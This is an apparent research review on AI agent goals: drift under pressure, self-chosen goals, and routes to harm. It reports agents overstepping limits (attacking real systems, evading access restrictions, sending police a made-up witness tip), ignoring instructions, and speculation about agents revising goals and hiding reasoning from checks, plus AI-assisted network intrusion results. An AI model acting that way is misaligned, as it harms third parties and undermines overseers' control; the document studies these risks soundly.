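The old goal determines the values of "in stock" and "sold", but not q, the value of a reserved tin, because the old model had no separate category for reserved tins. If the old label came from counting the shelf, q should be 1. If it came from checking whether the website would accept an order, q should be 0.

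The choice of q affects what the agent does. It orders more Assam when its count falls below twenty tins. With 26 tins on the shelf, 10 of them reserved, the count is 16 + 10q, so the agent reorders only if q is below 0.4. Setting q to 1 also creates an odd incentive, since the agent could keep its score up by never posting reserved tins.

De Blanc's method would produce a value for q by comparing how the states behave and what the agent sees in each. But this comparison leaves out the owner's reason for wanting stock. A reserved tin is no use to her if she wants to fill new orders, though it counts in full if she wants to insure the contents of the shop.

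Unlike de Blanc's agent, an agent built on a language model can guess why someone wants tea in stock, or ask them. This should settle most everyday cases as long as the agent is trying to do what the person meant, but if training has left it pursuing the stock figure itself, it has no reason to ask.

### Concepts that survive translation

Some concepts are much more likely than others to carry over when an AI's way of representing the world changes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions using different internal concepts, and prove when one agent's concept must be recoverable from the other's. The concept has to meet two conditions. First, if an observer already knows the concept's value, looking at one part of the world reveals nothing more about another part. Second, each part is enough by itself to reveal the value.

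Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at thermal equilibrium. Any single chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict those of a distant one. Because every chunk contains this information, any other model that explains what the chunks have in common must include it too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only concepts meeting both conditions have this guarantee, and their results hold approximately when the conditions do. De Blanc's agent could therefore probably recover its temperature goal after learning quantum physics, provided that its old theory and the new one make nearly the same predictions about the gas.

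"In stock" was almost as safe as long as the shelf, the website and the accounts always agreed. A reserved tin causes trouble because it is on the shelf but can't be bought on the website.

A human value may turn out to have more than one meaning when circumstances change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of an AI that learned in training to value transparency, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Once systems can invent clear but false explanations, transparency could mean either clarity or accuracy, and the original training didn't distinguish the two. Retraining on new data can correct an ordinary statistical shift, but here someone first has to decide which meaning to keep.

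### Goals, beliefs and rewards

Researchers can't tell whether an agent has kept its goal unless they know what the goal was, and they can't work that out from its behaviour alone. Suppose an agent that manages a tea supply lets the Assam run out. It may have been trying to keep Assam in stock but planned badly, or it may have planned well to get rid of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour fits any goal, given a suitable account of how the agent plans. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the opposite goal, combined with a planner that always aims for the worst result by its own standard, explains the same behaviour about as simply. The paper is about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. To infer a goal, observers have to assume something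 they can't observe, such as that the agent is roughly competent.

An observer who knows an agent's goal and knows that it is competent may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each works in its usual patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In one causal model that fits all the earlier data, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these new patients and the second in 80%. In another model that fits the data equally well, the figures are 80% and 40%. Two AIs with the same goal would make opposite choices if they had learned different models, and their past behaviour would not show which model each had learned.

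Rewards are ambiguous in a similar way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI that answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its trainers can't observe directly. The AI might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the trainers would judge true. Both kinds of AI give the same answers as long as the trainers judge correctly. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an AI that reports what it believes, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The proof doesn't show how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

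### What counts as keeping a goal

An agent could keep its goal through one sort of change and lose it through another, so it helps to separate four tests.

| Test | Example in the tea shop | Experiments so far |
|---|---|---|
| New encoding of the same task | The stock list arrives as a photograph instead of a spreadsheet | Rotated and reflected grids |
| New environment | The agent moves to a shop with different suppliers and software | Unfamiliar games, a simulated emergency room |
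| Pressure from a competing goal | Customers keep urging the agent to put the environment before profit | Simulated investing, coding tasks |
| Real change of concepts | "In stock" turns out to cover two different things | Almost none |

ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of new environments, measures how well a system works out a new goal more than whether it keeps an old one. De Blanc's corridor, the closest thing to a test of changed concepts, was a calculation using models he wrote by hand. Constantin's argument depends mainly on changes of concepts, so experiments have barely tested its hardest part.

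### An agent on a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested an agent on new encodings and also examined the inside of its model. The agent, built on OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, crossed grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, ranging from open floors to mazes. It picked a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on one particular layout. However, the text symbols for walls and goals stayed the same, which makes this a much milder change than going from a spreadsheet to a photograph.

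Irrelevant objects did distract the agent. When it needed a key to open a door on its route, it fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association partly competed with the goal in its prompt.

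They then used probes to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activity. The probes identified roughly 70 to 75% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the agent's errors therefore look like attempts to reach the right goal using an inaccurate map. Some of that 58% must be luck, since there are only four possible moves.

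Other probes recovered parts of the agent's plan. After the agent finished reasoning, the probes predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it reasoned, they predicted its next five moves exactly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the agent's choices changed only when the researchers altered the activity in all the network's layers at once. Altering a single layer had no effect on them, so it isn't yet clear that the map the researchers found guides the moves.

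Google DeepMind's measure of goal-directedness compares an agent's results with its ability. It is meant to distinguish an agent that can't do a task from one that isn't using its ability, without examining the agent's internals. Besides the task of building the tallest tower, Everitt and colleagues set one in which a fifth of the agent's actions failed at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted the work. No model did this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly on goal-directedness because they used nearly all their ability. GPT-4o scored lower because it did no better than the others on the whole task, even though it could carry out a building plan almost perfectly when tested on that separately.

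The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But a model that scored low on pursuing the goal in its prompt may have been pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

### Drift under pressure

An agent that merely gets distracted by a key hasn't met anyone who wants it to do something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each agent had to maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. News stories and emails then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to change. The main score compares the share of its budget that the agent put into the right stocks:

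goal drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

All four models drifted. With a prompt that only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. The high scores therefore partly reflect how the models interpreted the vaguer instructions. A human manager given those instructions and many worried emails from the fund's stakeholders might also conclude that the job had changed.

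In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with 64 such rounds, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

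Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. Replacing the profit-seeking rounds with meaningless text of the same length caused little drift. Keeping the rounds but replacing the agent's replies with nonsense caused more drift, which increased with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so they treat this explanation as only suggestive.

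In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models (*Inherited Goal Drift*). These models showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The prompt was even more explicit than the strong one from 2025, so comparing this result with the earlier scores of 0.51 to 0.93 would be misleading. But GPT-4o mini still drifted with the new prompt, so the newer models really were better at keeping their goal.

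Newer models were less robust when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds, then had a newer model continue from its record for another ten. In a separate test, a model pursued profits for 15 rounds before the researchers edited its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its input) to make cutting emissions the goal.

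| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After the researchers reversed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Went back to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept pursuing the old goal |

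This matters in practice because companies increasingly have agents hand work to one another, and a cheap model's mistake could carry over to a better one. The newest models in the table are about a year old, so current ones may do better. Results also varied with the setting, and in a simulated emergency room, most of the same models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

A model's own values can also override its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in a row. In one experiment, the instructions were to make a payment service faster by leaving out a repeated security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to keep it. GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the instructions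 were to put security first and the comments gave reasons to put speed first. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly drifted in this experiment, though each drifted in at least one other experiment. An attacker who could edit a company's code might exploit this by planting false security warnings.

Agents can also drift from their goals without outside pressure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the agent running out of room for its history. Compressing that history to save space may also cause drift, because the shorter version may silently omit something.

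As late as October 2026, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* described drift as hard to detect and correct as it happens, because it builds up from steps that each look plausible. An agent can check its work before it finishes, but by then it may have wasted a lot of effort. The paper proposes training a second agent to notice and correct drift along the way.

### The trouble with steadfast agents

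An agent whose goal drifts is unreliable and may start to treat a means as an end. For example, if the tea shop's owner told her agent to save cash before Christmas so that it could buy more tea, the agent might still be hoarding cash in March.

Yet drift also offers some protection. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent can't deceive people for long if it can't keep a goal. An agent that resists drift wouldn't have this limitation and might also be less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

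In their emergency room scenario, the agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying in each round, and the agent received messages urging it to see the sickest first. Most of the newer models stuck to the assigned goal, which counts as success in a test of goal drift, although many people would have preferred them to abandon it.

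A model can resist pressure and still accept correction, as GPT-5.1 did in the investment tests. But it could easily tell whom to obey, because the assigned goal was always in the system prompt and the pressure came from elsewhere. Editing a prompt might also not change a goal that a model had acquired in training. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts and recommended that later research examine those acquired in training.

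## Whether AI systems form goals of their own

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that AI systems mostly formulate goals only within particular fields, and lack the drives they would need for open-ended exploration. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have run agents without giving them a goal to see what they do. How to interpret the results depends on what "forming a goal" means, because people use the phrase for at least four different things.

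### Four meanings of forming a goal

The least demanding is dividing an assigned task into subgoals, which agents already do routinely.

An agent can also infer a goal from its surroundings. Suppose the tea shop's owner starts her agent without instructions, and it finds a half-finished order form, completes it and sends it. Players of ARC-AGI-3 also infer a goal when they work out what counts as winning a game. These inferences can be wrong, as when the agent studied by Arghal and colleagues collected keys that opened nothing.

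Choosing a goal is different, because the situation doesn't determine which one to choose. For example, the agent might find the shop in perfect order and decide to write a history of Assam.

Finally, an agent might reflect on its highest aims and revise them. After a year of following the owner's instructions, it might conclude that its real purpose was to promote tea, and that following her instructions had only been a means of doing so.

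In practice, it is hard to tell whether an agent has chosen a goal itself or inferred one from what people seem to want. An agent told to "do what you want" may guess that the researcher hopes to see something interesting, and provide it. This problem affects nearly all the experiments on agents that are given no task.

### Curiosity as a reward

Researchers have been building agents that choose their own activities since at least 1991. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, review this work. Its basic method is to reward an agent for something other than success at a task. Some designs reward novelty or surprise, measured by how badly the agent predicted what it would see. The weakness of rewarding surprise is that a screen full of random static stays surprising forever, so the agent may never leave it. Other designs reward learning progress instead:

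reward = prediction error before practice − prediction error after practice

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions earns 15 points if its error in predicting how blocks fall drops from 40% to 25%. It earns nothing for watching random static, where its error never falls, or for repeating what it has already mastered. It therefore keeps moving to whatever it is currently getting better at. Autotelic agents also generate specific goals, such as putting the red block on the blue one, and practise them.

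Nobody told such an agent to stack the blocks, but a programmer decided that it should pursue learning progress. Cloos and colleagues point out that in all these systems, an engineered signal still defines what counts as development. On that view, stacking blocks is only a subgoal of an aim the designer chose. One could reply that children form goals of their own, such as building a tower, even though their curiosity is a product of evolution.

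*OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) would distinguish the two cases by where the agent's standards come from. An autonomous agent gets them from what it needs to persist, so what today's language model agents do is "sophisticated automation, not autonomy". Deep Dish similarly argues that agency needs something at stake. Masumori's criterion can answer whose goal the tower is, but the answer would be the same whatever the agent did with the blocks. Knowing how much the built-in reward leaves open is more useful for predicting behaviour. A designer who rewards learning progress can predict that the agent will look for things it can learn, but not which ones.

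### Inventing tasks

Language models can come up with a goal without a curiosity reward, by writing one down. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent a prompt that encouraged curiosity and told it to propose a task whenever the user hadn't supplied one. The agent then carried out the task and could save notes for the next run.

The agent solved its tasks very well but chose them badly. Over several runs it decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker and a temperature converter, all common exercises in the text that models learn from. It sometimes forgot to record that it had finished a task, so it set itself the same one again. When the prompt encouraged it to explore its files, it often read the same few repeatedly. If a user suggested something more novel, it adjusted its next task but didn't write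 the advice down, so the effect soon wore off.

Nachkov and colleagues suspect that the model had no training in choosing tasks, and they expect such training to help. They used Qwen3-4B, a very small model even in 2025, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best agents of late 2026. They also point out that, whatever the model, an agent's system prompt and software limit what it can choose, even when it seems to choose freely.

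### Ten cycles with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time three times each. He told each agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered but seldom started a conversation. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next.

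In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, read about ant colonies and proposed a route-finding algorithm in which a repellent scent marks bad paths. It wrote a program to test the idea but had no way to run it, so it worked through the code in its reasoning and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. One agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes instead. In the remaining seven runs, the agent mostly philosophised about its own nature.

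The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs. Szeider ran most of the models at settings that make their output less random, so three similar runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Grok 4, however, showed a different pattern in each run, even at the least random of these settings.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had only a notebook and a message line, and ten cycles is a short time for such goals to develop.

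### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments. They put 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island for thirty hours. Each agent had a body that could walk, jump, carry and throw. The island had hills of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its memory of the session but kept the notes and programs it had written. The prompt didn't tell the agents to create, experiment or play.

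They did all three. Agents climbed hills, built towers and bowled the rock at rows of cubes. One spent most of an hour spelling its name, and later built a stone heart in memory of the ring it had thrown into the sea. Another drew a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, checking its list of earlier drawings to avoid repeats. A third claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, noticed that they had happened too fast to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

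Some of what the agents learned was useful. Cloos and colleagues later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point. Agents with thirty hours of experience placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for new ones. Six agents had discovered that an object flies much higher if the thrower jumps first, which the island's designers didn't know. When the researchers deleted this trick from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the peak, up from 60 seconds.

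Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents' behaviour came from a file in each workspace that described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. They ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the model made a large difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the file but did far fewer kinds of things, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. Those ten also ran in different coding software, which may explain part of the gap. But among three Claude models in the same software, an AI judge rating playfulness gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

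Even without the file, the agents did not run entirely on their own, because the software automatically sent a message asking an agent to continue whenever it stopped. Some agents answered several of these messages with a single full stop and did nothing else. So the experiment shows that a model can choose what to do when outside software keeps prompting it to continue.

### A free week and five dollars

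People have also given agents free time on the real internet. For a week in October 2025, the organisers of the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work alongside each other, told the agents to choose their own goals. They ruled out documents and spreadsheets because the agents had been making so many. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 made computer art, o3 tried to build a program that fetched NASA's astronomy picture of the day, GPT-5 archived AI research papers, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a document on AI ethics despite the rule. On the third day an organiser had to remind the agents to pursue their own goals instead of waiting.

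In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a $5 credit card to spend however they wished. Seven refused it, and the three that spent the money all gave it to charity. Developers train models to be helpful and modest, so both responses may come from that training. It would have been much more worrying if an agent had bought itself more computing time.

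### Choosing which potion to make

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and people choose goals when both can choose freely, using a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks one of six potions to attempt, then picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe worked. Some recipes contain clues to others. A surprise test at the end asks for all the recipes, including two for potions that were never on offer. Players get no extra reward for learning, so a person who tries to learn every recipe is probably doing it out of interest.

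The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. People gradually worked out recipes and then rehearsed them in turn. They spread their attempts widely, which Molinaro and colleagues measured with

H = −(sum over all potions of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of rounds in which a player chose a given potion. Someone who chooses the same potion every time scores 0, and someone who chooses all six equally often scores 1.79. People averaged 1.67.

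| Player | Behaviour in the free rounds | Result in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|
| People | Explored, then rehearsed in cycles; 40% of attempts correct | 64% correct on familiar potions, with wide variation |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B | More accurate than people, largely by repeating what already worked | Much worse than in the free rounds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less accurate than people | Poor |
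| Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments | Less accurate than people, and switched potions more often | Poor |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Explored and rehearsed much as people did | Nearly perfect on familiar potions |

Even Gemini's runs varied less than people did. Asking models to reason step by step improved their scores, but most of the differences remained, and asking them to act like a student volunteer changed little. The differences also persisted when Molinaro and colleagues renamed the potions as acrobatic moves or nonsense words.

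A model that brews the same potion 100 times may have inferred that the point of the game is to get recipes right, in which case repeating a known recipe is the best strategy. People presumably saw the same feedback and decided that this would be boring. Whether the model inferred that goal or failed to choose one, the results are a reason for caution about using models to decide what is worth working on.

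The five models are also old. Molinaro and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the version of the game that people had played and reached the same conclusions, but they didn't test the models released in late 2026. Gemini's results show that the weakness wasn't universal even among the older models.

### Reconsidering the highest goal

The September 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes how a well-behaved agent could come to revise its aims. It imagines "SuperClaude", an agent roughly as capable as a focused human worker, with good intentions and some long-term memory. SuperClaude has learned to check its subgoals by asking what they are for. When it finishes sorting product reviews, it recalls that it did so to evaluate the product, and that it was evaluating the product because a user asked. One day it takes this questioning a step further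 and asks why it does what users ask.

Neither SuperClaude nor its developers know exactly what its goals are, because training has spread them across billions of weights. It might conclude that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended. It could just as well conclude that being harmless means forcing people to be safe, or that following instructions just means acting on earlier text, which it could write itself. It then saves its conclusion in its notes.

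Memory matters because a rare event needs to happen only once. If an agent has a chance p of reinterpreting its goal on any given day, and never goes back, the chance that it has done so after n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a thousand, this comes to 63% after 1,000 days. An agent that started each day afresh would still have a one in a thousand chance of working towards the wrong goal on day 1,000.

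Training discourages agents from changing goals, since an agent that abandons its task gets no reward. The essay argues that this pressure fades once the agent stops switching tasks during training, so it may be only just strong enough to prevent switching in the situations training covered.

Critics can object that questioning a goal doesn't help an agent achieve it. An agent that wants to fetch the coffee won't fetch it if it persuades itself to want something else. The essay accepts this but responds that an agent with a vague goal has a reason to clarify it. Critics can also object that a well-meaning agent will choose well-meaning goals, as decent ten-year-olds usually grow into decent adults. The essay responds that children have brain mechanisms for empathy that keep working while they think, and that language models have nothing equivalent.

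One reader raised a stronger objection, that an agent may be able to think about a goal without being able to drop it. People who question whether they want to feel thirsty still feel thirsty. Developers have put enormous amounts of computing into making models follow instructions, so that habit may be just as hard to reason away. Hunger strikers overrule a basic drive on principle, but most still drink. Developers can also have software check every change to an agent's notes about its goals before saving it. The essay predicts that such checks will delay the problem but not prevent it indefinitely, partly because a clever agent might learn to hide its reasoning.

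In September 2025, the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some versions of GPT-4o had begun to claim that they were conscious and wanted to survive, usually after long conversations with users on the subject. In about 13% of interactions in Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Opus 4 began expressing a kind of spiritual bliss within 50 turns, even when it had a task.

Later experiments are more systematic. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which six models revised their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and no model adopted values that favoured deception or harm. But those three values were present from the first revision, so they probably came from training, and reflection probably added little. In one case, GPT-4o made more than 100 revisions that a judge couldn't tell apart from the versions before them, which suggests it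 was rewording its values without reconsidering them.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some of them edit those values as they worked. The spread between the groups' average scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when agents could edit them. Editing the values therefore affected the work, and it seems to have weakened the influence of the values that people had supplied.

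A model's stated values are a poor guide to how it will act. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o often mentioned power and achievement in its reasoning, but these values seldom affected its replies, while values such as kindness usually did. Training may have taught the model which values to express.

The island experiment provides some evidence for the part of the argument about memory. One agent wrongly noted that jumping was useless for climbing, labelled the note verified and added the advice "Don't waste time trying". It never set foot on a raised platform in thirty hours, although the other agents climbed them repeatedly. This was a mistaken belief and not a new goal, but a mistaken note about the agent's purpose could last in the same way.

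### Choosing a goal or imitating someone who does

People play basketball, go bowling and draw Christmas trees for fun, and they write about doing so. An agent on the island might therefore be imitating a person with free time. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new to the agents and what they learned there improved their later performance. That is good evidence that the agents really pursued their goals, but they could have learned just as much while pursuing goals copied from human text.

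People get most of their goals from others too. A teenager who takes up the guitar because a friend plays has still chosen to play it. Whether a goal is self-set would therefore depend less on where the idea came from than on what keeps the agent working towards it.

If an agent is only playing a character, its goals should change when the prompt describes a different character. Removing the description of a curious explorer changed little for Opus 4.7, so the prompt wasn't sustaining its behaviour, though a model may also have a default character from training. Deleting an agent's notes would be another test. If the agent returned to the same project, the goal probably came from its weights; otherwise, it probably came from the notes. The 13 agents had the same weights and starting point but developed different habits. This suggests that their shared tendency to build and explore came from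 the model, and that one agent's 25 drawings came from its own history. Researchers could also test how much an agent will give up to continue its project.

If nothing interferes, an agent that imitates a wish to build a tower will build the same tower as one that actually wants to. The distinction could matter a great deal when someone tells the agent to stop. An agent playing a helpful character would probably stop at once, as the character would, whereas an agent with a lasting goal of its own might resume the project later. Nobody on the island asked an agent to abandon a project it had chosen, although this test would be easy to add.

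## Whether serious harm requires goals the AI formed itself

The agents on the island chose their own projects and harmed nobody. Other agents in 2026 attacked real computer systems and sent the police a made-up witness statement, usually while working on something a person had asked for.

An agent can come to do harm in at least four ways, which require different abilities.

| Route to harm | Example in the tea shop | What the agent needs | Evidence by December 2026 |
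|---|---|---|---|
| A person assigns a harmful goal | A rival tells an agent to break into the shop's computers | Skill at the task | Many real attacks |
| The agent pursues an acceptable goal by improper means | Told to raise sales, the agent invents customer reviews | Skill, and persistence when something is in the way | Tests, and some incidents on real websites |
| Training leaves an unintended goal | The agent has learned to pursue high sales figures and falsifies them | A goal that carries over from one task to the next | Experiments, often open to other explanations |
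| The agent sets its own goal | The agent decides to promote tea and spends the shop's money on it | The ability to choose a goal and keep it against instructions | A few ambiguous cases |

The routes overlap. An agent that falsifies sales figures once may have taken a shortcut, or it may have learned in training to pursue high figures. A single incident won't show which.

### Harmful goals from people

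When a person supplies the harmful goal, the agent needs only enough skill to pursue it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers running software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such program to breach the European Commission in October. The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

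The NCSC says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, because the agents exploit old weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC adds that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals much but will probably help them work faster and on a larger scale.

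Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% had used it to help them move through a network they had already broken into. The figures cover only people Anthropic caught, and they end six months before the rise the NCSC describes.

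These attacks are already a practical problem, but they don't refute Sarah Constantin's argument, which was about AI that is dangerous in its own right. Here the danger comes from the people who use the AI.

### Breaking into a network unaided

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how much an agent can do when a person supplies little more than the goal. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and, unlike its earlier networks, no deliberate weaknesses. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

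The technology reporter Ana Maria Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

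The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A real company's staff might have noticed the intruder within 15 hours, especially if it was as noisy as the agents the NCSC describes. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company.

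The improvement is still striking. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier test on a small, weakly defended network, and the AI Security Institute reported that it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts. The newer models still fail against some targets. Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated "elite".

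OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". The AI Security Institute says its results support that rating for both Astra models. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's highest danger level without choosing its own goal.

Safeguards on commercial models will also matter less if open models catch up, because people can run open models without safeguards. In 2025 open models were six to ten months behind the best models overall in cyber skills, and the AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in 2026. If that gap held, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would be available without safeguards during 2027. But the institute warned that its measurements didn't predict whether open models would match the big advances of spring 2026 or later ones.

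### Acceptable goals and improper means

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms. The model found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

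The tip went to spam and no detective followed it up. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September when checking its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and made the incident public on 9 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

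The incident looks more like a failure to understand the situation than determined pursuit of a goal, since filling in a form takes very little agency and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Other cases in Anthropic's October report are closer to Nate Soares's argument that capable agents remove obstacles. Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be sure of catching such behaviour.

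Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

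Attacking a real company is an understandable mistake for an agent whose developer has told it the company is fake, but that mistake explains only part of what happened. When Anthropic later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from their assigned exercise, hid evidence or tried to work with other agents, and that they sometimes tried to stop.

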